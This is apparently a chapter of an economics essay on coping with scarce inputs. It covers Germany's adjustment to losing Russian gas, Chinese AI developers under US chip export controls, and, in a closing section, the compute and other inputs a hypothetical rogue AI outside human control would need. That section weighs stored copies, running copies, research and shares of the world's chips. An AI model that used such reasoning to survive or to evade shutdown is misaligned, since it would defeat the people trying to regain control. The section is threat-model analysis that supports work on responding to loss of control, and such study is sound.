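The case for a small loss starts from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Applied to a small cut in one input, it gives:

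loss of output ≈ the input's share of total spending × the proportional cut

The rule works because the price of gas in a well-functioning market roughly equals its marginal value, and a small cut costs the economy only that. Germany spent about 1 per cent of its national expenditure on gas, so a 30 per cent cut should cost about 0.4 per cent of output. (The calculation uses logarithms, in which a fall to 70 per cent of the old level counts as 35.7 per cent.)

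Hulten's theorem underestimates the damage from large cuts, because the marginal value of gas rises as it runs short. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends the theorem to large shocks. In their analysis, the extra damage depends on how easily producers can replace one input with another, how industries are linked and how costs change with the scale of production. Baqaee and Farhi found that including this extra damage almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

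A model with two inputs, gas and everything else, shows how this works. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between them is constant and the supply of everything else does not change. Then

Y = [α × g^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is output as a fraction of its old level, g is the fraction of the gas that remains, α is gas's original share of spending and σ is the elasticity.

For a 30 per cent cut, g is 0.7. With α at 0.01 and σ at 0.1, the exponent on g is −9, and 0.7 to the power −9 is 24.8. The bracket comes to 0.248 + 0.99, or 1.238. Raising that to the power −1/9 gives 0.977, so the country loses 2.3 per cent of its output. That is more than six times the loss under Hulten's rule, but far less than the 30 per cent loss under fixed proportions. The same formula gives the other losses in this table.

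| Gas lost | σ = 1 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0 (fixed proportions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 11.3% | 30% |
| 40% | 0.5% | 7.3% | 23.6% | 40% |

Moll and colleagues point to the 20 per cent row, where raising the elasticity from zero to just 0.05 reduces the loss from 20 per cent to 2.7. Gas is such a small part of the economy that even a little substitution prevents most of the loss. But in the next row, a 30 per cent cut at the same elasticity reduces output by 11.3 per cent, close to Krebs's worst case. Someone who thought substitution was possible but very hard, and who expected a deep cut, could therefore still predict a severe loss.

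One way to check whether an elasticity is realistic is to look at the gas bill it implies. In this model, a 30 per cent cut would raise gas's share of spending from 1 per cent to 20 per cent if the elasticity were 0.1, and to 90 per cent if it were 0.05. People would surely find ways to use less gas long before it took 90 per cent of their spending. Forecasts of an enormous loss of output usually imply an enormous gas bill too, so forecasters can test them by asking whether anyone would pay that much.

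The same idea gives a quick estimate for more complicated economies. The forecaster multiplies the cut by the average of gas's shares of spending before and after it, instead of by the original share alone. In one calculation, Bachmann and colleagues assumed that the share would quadruple, from 1.2 to 4.8 per cent. The average is 3 per cent, so a 30 per cent cut would cost about 1 per cent of national expenditure. Their guess for the second share was good. As supplies tightened, the actual share rose from around 1 per cent to around 4. In the two-input model, that rise and the 20 per cent fall in gas use that followed would fit an elasticity of about 0.14. This figure is rough because it compares a peak in prices with an average fall in use over nine months.

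The input's original share of spending also matters. If that share is 2 per cent, a 20 per cent cut in supply at an elasticity of 0.05 reduces output by 4.5 per cent instead of 2.7. Oil's share is about that large, which is one reason the oil shocks of the 1970s did more harm.

### Why the calendar mattered

The elasticity also depends on how much time people have to adjust. A glassworks probably can't switch its furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight, but one German firm made the switch during the crisis. Substitution tends to get easier with time, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle, after a similar rule in chemistry.

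German gas demand is about three times as high in winter as in summer, mainly because of heating. If supplies stopped in April, industry would have until the next winter to prepare, so Bachmann and colleagues argued that an immediate embargo would not be much more dangerous than a later one. They also advised the government to commit to high gas prices for a long period, so that households and firms would start adjusting at once.

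Russia gave Germany more warning than most wartime attackers would. It began holding back gas in the summer of 2021, when state-controlled Gazprom also kept Germany's largest storage site almost empty. European gas prices rose from less than €20 a megawatt-hour at the start of that year to nearly €150 in December. In June 2022 Russia cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, its main direct pipeline to Germany, to 40 per cent. It later cut the flow to about 20 per cent, then stopped it completely on 31 August. Underwater explosions destroyed the pipeline four weeks later.

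### How Germany covered the gap

Moll and colleagues compared the nine months from July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months of the previous three years. Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 per cent of its earlier consumption, and put an extra 10 per cent into storage. Additional gas from other countries provided 33 per cent, and lower consumption provided another 20 per cent.

| | Earlier gas use (TWh) | July 2022 to March 2023 (TWh) | Change |
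|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 373 | 276 | −26% |
| Households and small businesses | 339 | 281 | −17% |
| Power stations | 87 | 85 | −2% |
| Total | 799 | 642 | −20% |

GDP grew by about 2 per cent in 2022, though it fell by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter, and then stagnated through the first three quarters of 2023. These changes over time do not directly measure the loss, because the forecasts compared GDP with what it would have been if the gas had kept flowing. But if the loss had been 12 per cent, GDP would otherwise have grown by about 12 per cent, which is implausible.

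#### Gas from elsewhere

New supplies closed more of the gap than lower consumption did. Norway provided almost half of the additional gas. Most of the rest was LNG, which came largely through terminals in neighbouring countries. Germany opened its first LNG terminal only in December 2022, and its new terminals added gas equal to about 3 per cent of earlier consumption.

Germany also made up for much of the lost supply by exporting less gas. It used to export much of what it imported. Its monthly pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres, but its imports minus exports fell by only about 2 billion. In a comment published with the retrospective, the economist James Hamilton calls this the biggest single reason why the cut-off did less damage than people had feared.

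Germany's neighbours also had to use less gas. Consumption in the European Union as a whole fell by 18 per cent, including in countries that had bought little from Russia, and high prices in Germany drew in the gas they had saved. Europe also outbid other buyers for LNG. Asian imports fell from 273 million tonnes to 252 million in 2022. China accounted for most of the drop, although its slow recovery from the pandemic may explain part of it. The gas that other countries did not use was reallocated to Germany, although German statistics show it as a new source.

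#### The weather

Moll and colleagues estimate that mild weather accounted for only 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours (TWh) of gas that Germany saved in 2022, though many Germans credit a mild winter with getting them through. The estimate is based on heating degree days, which add up how far the temperature falls below 18°C. Germany had 2,736 in 2022, compared with about 2,850 expected from the long-term warming trend. The winter's average temperature, a cruder measure, was 2.9°C, slightly colder than the average of the four winters before.

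The weather therefore accounts for about 13 per cent of the saving. The average for the previous decade was higher than the baseline used here, at 2,933 degree days. Using that average instead would raise the weather's share to about a fifth, but most of the saving would still need another explanation.

Germany was unlucky in other ways. French nuclear plants broke down, a drought reduced hydroelectric output, and a fire closed a large American LNG plant for eight months. In their second paper, Bachmann and colleagues had expected power stations to cut their gas use by 45 per cent. The stations cut it by 2 per cent, because Europe needed gas to replace the missing electricity.

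#### Subsidies

Subsidies do not increase the supply of gas, and they can encourage people to burn more by making it cheaper. Germany's main scheme, the "gas price brake", largely avoided this by basing its payments on past consumption. Each customer received a credit equal to 80 per cent of that consumption multiplied by the difference between the current price and 12 cents a kilowatt-hour.

A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of gas at 5 cents each paid €500. At 25 cents, the same amount costs €2,500, but the credit of €1,040 reduces the bill to €1,460. Because the credit does not depend on current use, the household still saves 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour it does without. Under a simple price cap of 12 cents, it would save only 12 cents. However, the government weakened the incentive to save by temporarily cutting value-added tax on gas from 19 to 7 per cent.

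The credits may have helped GDP by keeping up consumer spending. Moll and colleagues say that leaving out such effects was probably the biggest gap in the original analysis. Hamilton points out that their simple formula holds the use of labour and machinery constant, which rules out a recession by assumption. Two later studies that allowed for weaker spending estimated maximum losses of just under 3 per cent and 3.4 per cent, so the omission did not make the forecast badly wrong. Still, we cannot attribute the mild outcome to substitution alone.

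#### Who gave up gas

Industry accounted for more than three-fifths of the fall in German gas consumption. If the whole economy had needed gas in fixed proportion to output, industrial production would have fallen by about as much as industry's gas use, which fell by 26 per cent.

Germany's production losses were concentrated in the most energy-intensive industries (paper, refining, chemicals, metals, and glass and other minerals), where output fell by close to 20 per cent. These industries made up 16.4 per cent of industrial production, so this fall alone would have reduced the total by a little over 3 per cent. Output in the rest of industry declined only slightly. In the Netherlands, industrial gas use fell by almost 30 per cent while industrial output rose.

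Imports stopped the gas shortage from cascading through German industry. BASF made less ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to produce, and imported it from its American plant and other producers. German imports of aluminium, plastics and rubber tyres also grew as domestic production fell. According to one study of German industry, only 300 products accounted for about 90 per cent of industrial gas use, and many of them were widely traded. By importing such goods, Germany was in effect importing the gas used to make them abroad, so its own gas statistics exaggerate how much gas it managed to do without.

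In the 2024 journal version of their forecast, Bachmann and colleagues explain the limited loss by both substitution and reallocation along the production chain. A chemical company that switched to oil and one that closed a plant both reduced industrial gas use, but only the second gave up a product. Separating substitution from reallocation would require figures for gas use in each industry, which the German statistical office had not released when the retrospective appeared.

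Tarek Hassan, another economist who commented on the retrospective, looked at what German companies told investors in the second half of 2022. Of 157 statements about coping with the shortage, 30 per cent were about other fuels, 25 per cent about lower consumption and 23 per cent about new gas suppliers. These percentages don't measure how much gas each response saved or replaced, but they suggest that firms relied on several responses at once.

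### Would an earlier cut-off have been worse?

Sceptics argued that Germany got through the winter only because it had kept buying and storing Russian gas until August. Moll and colleagues tested this by subtracting those purchases from German stocks. Germany had received about 100 TWh of Russian gas since April, and had about 160 TWh in storage when winter ended. Without the purchases, it would have had about 60 TWh left, or a quarter of its storage capacity. In a winter as cold as that of 2021, Germany would have used roughly another 60 TWh and nearly emptied its storage, unless people had saved more.

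Germans probably would have saved more gas under an April embargo, because prices would have risen earlier. But the calculation leaves out the extra cost of those higher prices, so it shows only that Germany would have had enough gas, not that an embargo would have cost no more than what actually happened.

### The case that Germany lost more

ECONtribute's *How Germany Made It Through Winter Without Russian Gas* (2023) reports that in May 2023, when the first GDP figures for the winter were out, Schularick said they "should finally end" the previous year's debate. The debate continued, and Krebs, like Moll and Schularick, had his own forecast to defend. In *Can Price Controls Be Optimal?* (2024), he and Weber calculated that at the beginning of 2024 German GDP was 7 per cent below its pre-pandemic trend and real wages were 10 per cent below theirs. They think the government handled the first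 months well but introduced the price brake too late. In their view, the brake worked for households but did not protect industry properly, which made further stagnation more likely.

A gap from trend includes the effects of everything that slowed growth after the trend line was drawn. If GDP had been growing by 1.5 per cent a year and then stood still for four years, it would end up about 6 per cent below trend, whatever the cause. Hamilton notes that German output had essentially stagnated since 2019, well before the invasion, though he counts energy among the causes of its later weakness. The 7 per cent is therefore closer to an upper limit on the damage from the gas crisis than to an estimate of it.

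The wage figure points to a more serious weakness in the optimists' case. A country that pays four times as much for imported gas can produce as much as before and still be poorer, because more of what it produces goes to pay foreign suppliers. Real GDP doesn't measure this loss. Bachmann and colleagues knew this and also calculated the fall in national expenditure, which reflects the higher price of imports. But the public argument was mostly about GDP, which was a poor guide to how the crisis felt to people paying the bills.

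Lasting industrial decline is harder to judge from a one-year forecast. By the summer of 2023 wholesale gas was cheaper than it had been in 2021, but energy-intensive output was still well below its old level. Some firms may have been waiting for prices to settle, and others may have moved production abroad for good. Moll and colleagues' data end too early to show which. If plants close for good, the imports that prevented a collapse in the first winter will have permanently replaced what those plants made. That would be a real loss to their workers, even if the effect on the economy as a whole was small.

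### What a war economy could not copy

Germany adjusted mostly through prices. When gas became too expensive, ammonia makers used less of it, which left more for makers of car parts without any ministry having to choose between them. Wartime governments usually ration instead, which can work faster but depends on officials knowing who needs what.

In a market, gas goes to whoever will pay most for it, but a wartime government may have different priorities. Ammonia production was among the first that Germany cut in 2022, because American ammonia was cheaper. A blockade would stop those imports, and explosives are made from ammonia, so the government would probably protect domestic production for as long as it could. In 1944 Germany took nitrogen from its farms to keep its munitions plants running. Peacetime cuts would therefore overstate how much the same country could spare in a war.

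The attack was also narrow. Russia withdrew its own gas but could not stop Norway or the United States from selling theirs, and nobody was sinking LNG tankers or bombing German railways. Germany also had plenty of civilian production it could give up, unlike an economy already mobilised for war.

People may be more willing to go without in a war. German households began saving gas in March 2022, before most of their bills had gone up, and Hamilton suspects that many felt a duty to help after seeing tanks roll into Ukrainian villages. Harrison argues that people who blame the enemy for shortages will accept substitutes they would refuse in peacetime, while people who blame their own government will not. Germany showed signs of the second reaction too. Krebs and Weber note that support for the far-right AfD rose strongly in the summer of 2022, while the government was still deciding how to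 help with energy bills. Many things affect a party's support, so the timing alone does not show that gas prices caused the rise.

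## Chinese AI developers under American chip controls

Germany could buy gas from Norway when Russia stopped selling it, but Chinese AI developers have no comparable second source of advanced chips. The American company Nvidia dominates the market, and the United States has restricted Nvidia's sales to China since October 2022. AI developers use compute to train new models, run experiments on how to train them, and serve customers (inference). If Olson's reasoning applies, a developer short of chips will cut the least valuable of these uses and protect the others. The least valuable use is harder to identify here than it was with beer or timber.

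Nvidia answered the first controls with weakened chips for Chinese buyers, such as the H800 and later the H20. University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) recounts that the United States also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, in December 2024, and that during 2025 it put controls on the H20, lifted them, restored them and lifted them again. In January 2026 Washington began licensing the stronger H200, with a 25 per cent tariff and a cap of half the quantity sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By May it had approved 879,868 H200s and similar chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Beijing let few of them in, and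 about 600,000 remained in Hong Kong. On 16 November 2026 Washington restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence to equip any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 high-end Nvidia chips provide. Nvidia said the next day that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, and three days later the Treasury Secretary said that sales of older chips needed no further limits.

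### How developers divide their compute

At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who leads the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American compute may exceed China's by a factor of 10 to 100, and that American companies put a huge amount of it into research on the next generation of models. At his own company, he said, meeting delivery commitments alone took up the vast majority of compute (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

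If Lin is right, serving customers crowds out research at Alibaba, although an outsider might have expected the company to turn customers away first. Many of these customers also buy Alibaba's cloud services, and their payments help fund its models. A government that wanted the best possible model, unlike a company with contracts to honour, might put research first.

Company accounts give a different picture. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* reproduces the research group Epoch AI's estimates for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), and for the American company Anthropic.

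| | Research and development compute | Inference compute | Inference as share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax | $0.14 billion | $0.04 billion | 22% |
| Zhipu | $0.18 billion | $0.01 billion | 5% |

Both Chinese companies devoted a larger share of their compute to research than Anthropic did. They may have protected research, or they may have had fewer customers to serve. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* notes that Zhipu has installed models on customers' premises, so its compute bill leaves out some of the service its users received. A company that uses only 5 per cent of its compute to serve customers can free very little for research by dropping them. Anthropic spent about 18 times as much on compute as the other two combined, so the Chinese companies still spent far less on compute for research.

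Developers divide research compute between experiments and the final training runs that produce the models they release. In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that final runs took a minority of research compute at MiniMax, Zhipu and OpenAI. A company that follows the leaders should be able to copy what works, run fewer experiments and use more of its compute for final runs. MiniMax did use a larger share for them than OpenAI, but Zhipu did not. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* calculates that without the Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show whether scarcity makes developers run fewer experiments.

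### Turning customers away

Demand for AI services grew enormously in 2026, and several Chinese companies took steps to limit it. In January, Zhipu capped new sign-ups for its coding service at 20 per cent of their existing level (*Computing constraints force China’s Zhipu to restrict sign-ups for AI coding service*, reposted by 1001rss). In February, it raised prices by at least 30 per cent, but only for new subscribers (Li and Cash, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*). Another developer, Moonshot, suspended new subscriptions in July after releasing its Kimi K3 model. Shen (2026) attributes the suspension to surging demand and a shortage of compute (*Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

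Larger companies rationed access by raising prices. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) reports that Tencent Cloud raised prices for core models by more than 430 per cent in March, and that ByteDance doubled the price of its main model in June. In the first quarter, Zhipu charged companies 83 per cent more than in the previous quarter to connect their software to its models, yet the number of requests more than quadrupled.

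These measures held back the growth of service rather than reducing it, although they look like cuts to a low-priority use. The total amount of service still rose steeply. The limits also fell on new users. Zhipu restricted sign-ups because its existing users were getting poor performance, so the compute it saved probably went to those users and not to research. A worldwide boom in data centres also contributed to the shortage by making memory and processors scarce.

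### Which chips go where

Developers have more room to reallocate among kinds of chip. A Chinese developer can reserve its best Nvidia chips for training and serve customers on weaker ones, much as German manufacturers saved ball bearings for the machines that needed them. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026. Those cards are mostly useful for simpler work such as prefill, when a model processes a user's request before it begins to answer.

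Zhipu (2026) told investors in an August 2026 filing that it was serving customers on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips and that its cost per token, the small unit of text that models process, had fallen by 80 per cent since the start of the year. It reopened its coding service to all users the same month. If the Chinese chips replaced Nvidia chips in serving customers, Zhipu could have moved the Nvidia chips to training. The filing is a company's account of its own success, but the reopening is a visible sign that the shortage had eased.

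There are not enough weaker chips either. Tom's Hardware puts the 2026 supply from Chinese chip companies at up to 3.5 million chips and demand at well above 5 million. A rack of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips that cost about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. Part of that difference pays smugglers for their risk, but buyers would not pay nearly five times the normal price if they could meet their needs by cutting trivial uses of the chips they already have.

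Chinese officials have tried to decide who gets imported chips. In December 2025 they asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how they would use H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports that by January officials had told some companies they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for development labs or university research. That rule would have directed the best chips to research.

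None of these accounts describes officials assigning Chinese-made chips to chosen developers. In one reported transfer, the chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX itself chose to double its deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 and divert chips it had meant for its own use, according to TechCentral.ie's *Prices of Chinese AI chips soar due to shortage of HBM memory*. Beijing worsened the immediate shortage by keeping H200s out to encourage companies to buy domestic processors. Germany and Japan had made similar sacrifices in the 1930s to reduce their dependence on imports.

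Even a determined rationing office would struggle to match chips with users. At a Shanghai conference in November 2026, a manager at a state-linked network company said that there was a surplus and a shortage of computing power at the same time. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) explains that idle chips are often the wrong model, in the wrong region or free at the wrong hour.

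### Getting more from each chip

Developers can also substitute better methods for chips. Moonshot's founder said at the Beijing summit that a new training technique had doubled how much his company's model learned from a given amount of text. Lin's team had tested ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) because it could not run every experiment on one with 7 billion.

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many models in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It also scores them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

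| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 × 10²⁴ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

DeepSeek gained 13 points in a year with only about a quarter more training compute. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, using about an eleventh of the compute. A fixed-proportions model could not explain either result.

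The comparison overstates the Chinese developers' achievement, though. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and the table omits the experiments behind each model. American developers also became more efficient during those months, and a level of performance is easier to reach once someone else has shown it is possible.

### The measured gap

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the leading closed models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. An earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025 found a lag of three months.

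Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, but some Chinese models are closed and some open models are American. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Both figures may be too small. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from how the models are tested, since private testers often run open models through outside providers whose versions may perform worse. American laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased.

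In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that recent Chinese open models trailed the frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The best of them, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The institute measured only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so the narrowing gap it found does not contradict the slightly wider one Epoch AI found.

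### Why the gap does not measure the controls

The lag between Chinese and American models doesn't show how much the chip controls slowed China, because nobody can observe China without the controls. Suppose Chinese models trail by seven months. Weak controls might have added one month to a lag that would have been six months anyway. Or strong controls might have added 12 months to a lag of two, with reallocation and better methods then recovering seven.

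Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI and spoke at the summit, named chip manufacturing as a bottleneck but thought China might also lack enough people willing to take risks on unproven ideas. Such a shortage would be a reason to expect some gap with American developers even without the chip controls.

The controls also kept much less compute from China than their wording suggests. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly weakened versions, while smugglers brought in tens of thousands of better ones. Huawei made about 200,000 of its own. Chips bought under looser rules keep working after the rules tighten, so DeepSeek could train V3 on 2,048 H800s.

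Other developers rented chips they could not import. Tom's Hardware reports that Tencent arranged to lease 100,000 chips in South-East Asia through the American company Oracle, and that MiniMax, which has no training clusters of its own, leases compute in China and abroad. Rented chips are a new source of supply, like the Norwegian gas that reached Germany, so a good model trained on them is not evidence of how well its developer reallocated chips at home.

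Chinese developers may also have used American research through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger model whose owner has already paid for many of the experiments. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much worse than leading American models at exploiting software flaws despite its strength elsewhere. Copying answers may not pass on every skill equally well, but the test result cannot establish how Moonshot trained the model.

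### The case for the controls and the case against

Supporters of the controls can point to costs that capability scores don't measure. Huang (2026) reports an analysis that found restricted access to high-end chips to be the most critical cost burden for Chinese data centres (*China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs*). Domestic substitutes also depend on scarce memory, and TechCentral.ie reports that the price of Huawei's Ascend 910C rose from 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000 during 2026. A company that turns away subscribers loses revenue it could have spent on its next model.

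The damage to research may take longer to appear. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that developers need a lot of compute to test whether a new method still works at a larger scale. A developer with few chips can copy existing methods with little compute but will discover fewer new ones. If so, Chinese developers are early in a long campaign, when adaptation still hides the losses. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, told the Beijing summit that the gap with the United States might be widening even as Chinese open models won praise.

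Critics reply that scarcity has strengthened the industry it was meant to hold back. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the controls to faster Chinese chip production and argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficiency gains Chinese developers have published. The link between the controls and chip production is a correlation, and Beijing had its own reasons to want a domestic chip industry. But the controls did guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers with few alternatives.

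Open models also let Chinese developers reach users without running the models for them, because whoever downloads a model supplies the chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on one popular site. It argues that wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models and stay close to the frontier despite limited compute. Having fewer chips may therefore not mean having fewer users, although releasing open models brings in less money than selling access.

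The strongest criticism of the controls so far may be that Washington tightened them slowly and kept changing its mind, which gave developers four years to find other chips and better methods. This approach changed in November 2026, when the government moved to restrict chip rentals just as American AI companies were clamping down on distillation, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell whether losing rented chips or losing distillation caused it.

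## What a rogue AI would need and what it could give up

A Chinese developer short of chips still has to serve customers and satisfy investors. A rogue AI might have neither, so it could give up uses of chips that a company has to keep. Such a system is still hypothetical, so the best guide to its needs is what ordinary AI systems consume.

### The inputs

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, names five "survival dependencies" of an AI system outside human control: data centres, networks, electricity, production and autonomous robots. Gruetzemacher judges that the system would need all five to function worldwide, but that some of them would be enough on their own for it to survive in one place or region. Robots are on the list because they could do the physical work that people do now. Until they can, the system needs human labour, and money wherever it has to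 pay for labour, chips or power.

A rogue AI would need some of these inputs continuously, such as electricity, because a copy of the system stops as soon as its chips lose power. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at about 1.74 million H100e and the power capacity of its data centres at 1.9 gigawatts. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, including cooling and other overheads, or slightly less than an average American home uses.

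A copy of a rogue AI that loses its network connection can keep computing, but it can no longer affect anything outside the building. A copy running on chips that someone else pays for needs no money until the owner stops paying. Otherwise it has to pay for compute. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented compute in 2025, and if it used the equivalent of about a million H100 chips on average, a year of each chip cost about $16,000.

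Upkeep can wait a little longer, because a data centre keeps working for a while after the technicians leave. New hardware can wait longest. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that developers keep training leading models on a chip for a median of 3.9 years after its release, and that chips stay in wide use after that. Replacing them requires the cooperation of a long chain of companies. TSMC fabricates nearly all advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three other companies make most of the memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most complex machines TSMC needs. A rogue AI that lost their cooperation could not replace its chips, but it might not have to for several years.

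### Four uses of compute

Keeping a stored copy takes the least compute. An idle AI model is a set of files that take up disk space but use no processors. It does nothing while stored, but it can be run later. Gruetzemacher's plan for responding to a rogue AI allows for this. Governments would first have to end the system's ability to operate freely, even if it survived. They would then have to remove the remaining threat before lifting emergency measures, because a dormant copy could otherwise start again.

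Running a few copies requires the next smallest number of chips. A few copies can plan, write software and communicate, although they can't do much at once. The system could slow them down by giving them fewer chips, or pause them. A paused copy loses time but isn't destroyed, so the harm from pausing depends on whether the system's plans have deadlines.

Running many copies gives the system something like a workforce. If it loses some of its chips, it can stop the copies doing the least useful work. A system that has a great deal to do in the world, or has to react faster than the people opposing it, would lose more from each cut than one with a small task to finish.

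Research and training to improve the system take the most compute. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how a leading AI company would divide its compute in 2027 if AI systems were doing most of its research. Running the AI researchers would take only 5 to 10 per cent, their experiments 35 per cent, and generating data to train new models another 20 per cent. The forecast is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and Dean says this estimate depends far more on that scenario than the estimates of chip production do.

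Research is also the easiest large use of compute to postpone, because a trained model keeps its abilities when training stops, whereas German civilians grew weaker when their rations fell. But a rogue AI that postponed research would face opponents whose models kept improving. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, after two years the rogue AI could face models trained with 25 times as much compute as models of its own generation, and Gruetzemacher lists using other AI systems against a rogue AI among the first responses. Postponing research would therefore be a small disadvantage if the system wanted to finish something soon, and a large one if it expected a long struggle.

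### Shares of the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Installing chips takes time, so about 16 million were in operation if the delay was three months, and about 12 million if it was six. The calculations here use 16 million.

The number of chips per running copy is much less certain. Dean expected a leading company to have 15 to 20 million H100e by the end of 2027, and to run about a million copies of a very advanced AI on 6 per cent of them, or roughly one H100e per copy. Those copies would think at 50 times human speed, so slower ones might need less. But Dean also assumed two more years of progress in efficiency and chips designed specially for running models, so a copy today might need more.

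The figure of one H100e per copy is also an average over many copies. A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so its operator spreads it over several, which can serve many copies together. Even ten copies might need dozens of chips. Allowing for a factor-of-ten error in the assumption would cover most of these possibilities.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dean puts an H100's speed at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and assumes that training uses 40 per cent of it. At that rate, the run would take 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 160,000 H100e working for three months.

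| Use | H100e needed | Share of world stock | Share if the need is ten times smaller | Share if the need is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 running copies | 10 | 0.00006% | 0.000006% | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 running copies | 1,000 | 0.006% | 0.0006% | 0.06% |
| 100,000 running copies | 100,000 | 0.6% | 0.06% | 6% |
| Frontier training run, three months | 160,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 10% |

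The assumption hardly matters for a thousand copies, which would use less than a thousandth of the world's chips even in the last column. But it matters a lot for a hundred thousand copies, which at ten H100e each would need a million H100e, about as much as Epoch AI thinks Meta's main AI laboratory was using at the end of 2025.

A training run is harder to fit in than its share suggests, because it needs many chips working closely together and few sites have enough. Epoch AI lists a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana as the largest it knows of, with the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s. The run in the table would occupy almost a quarter of it for three months. Spreading the same work over a year would require the equivalent of only 40,000 H100s, but by then other developers would probably have moved on to much larger runs.

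One training run is also only part of the compute that improvement requires. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving customers in 2025. Half of its compute at the end of that year was about 870,000 H100e, or 5 per cent of the world's stock. A rogue AI would need about that much to do research on the scale of a leading laboratory.

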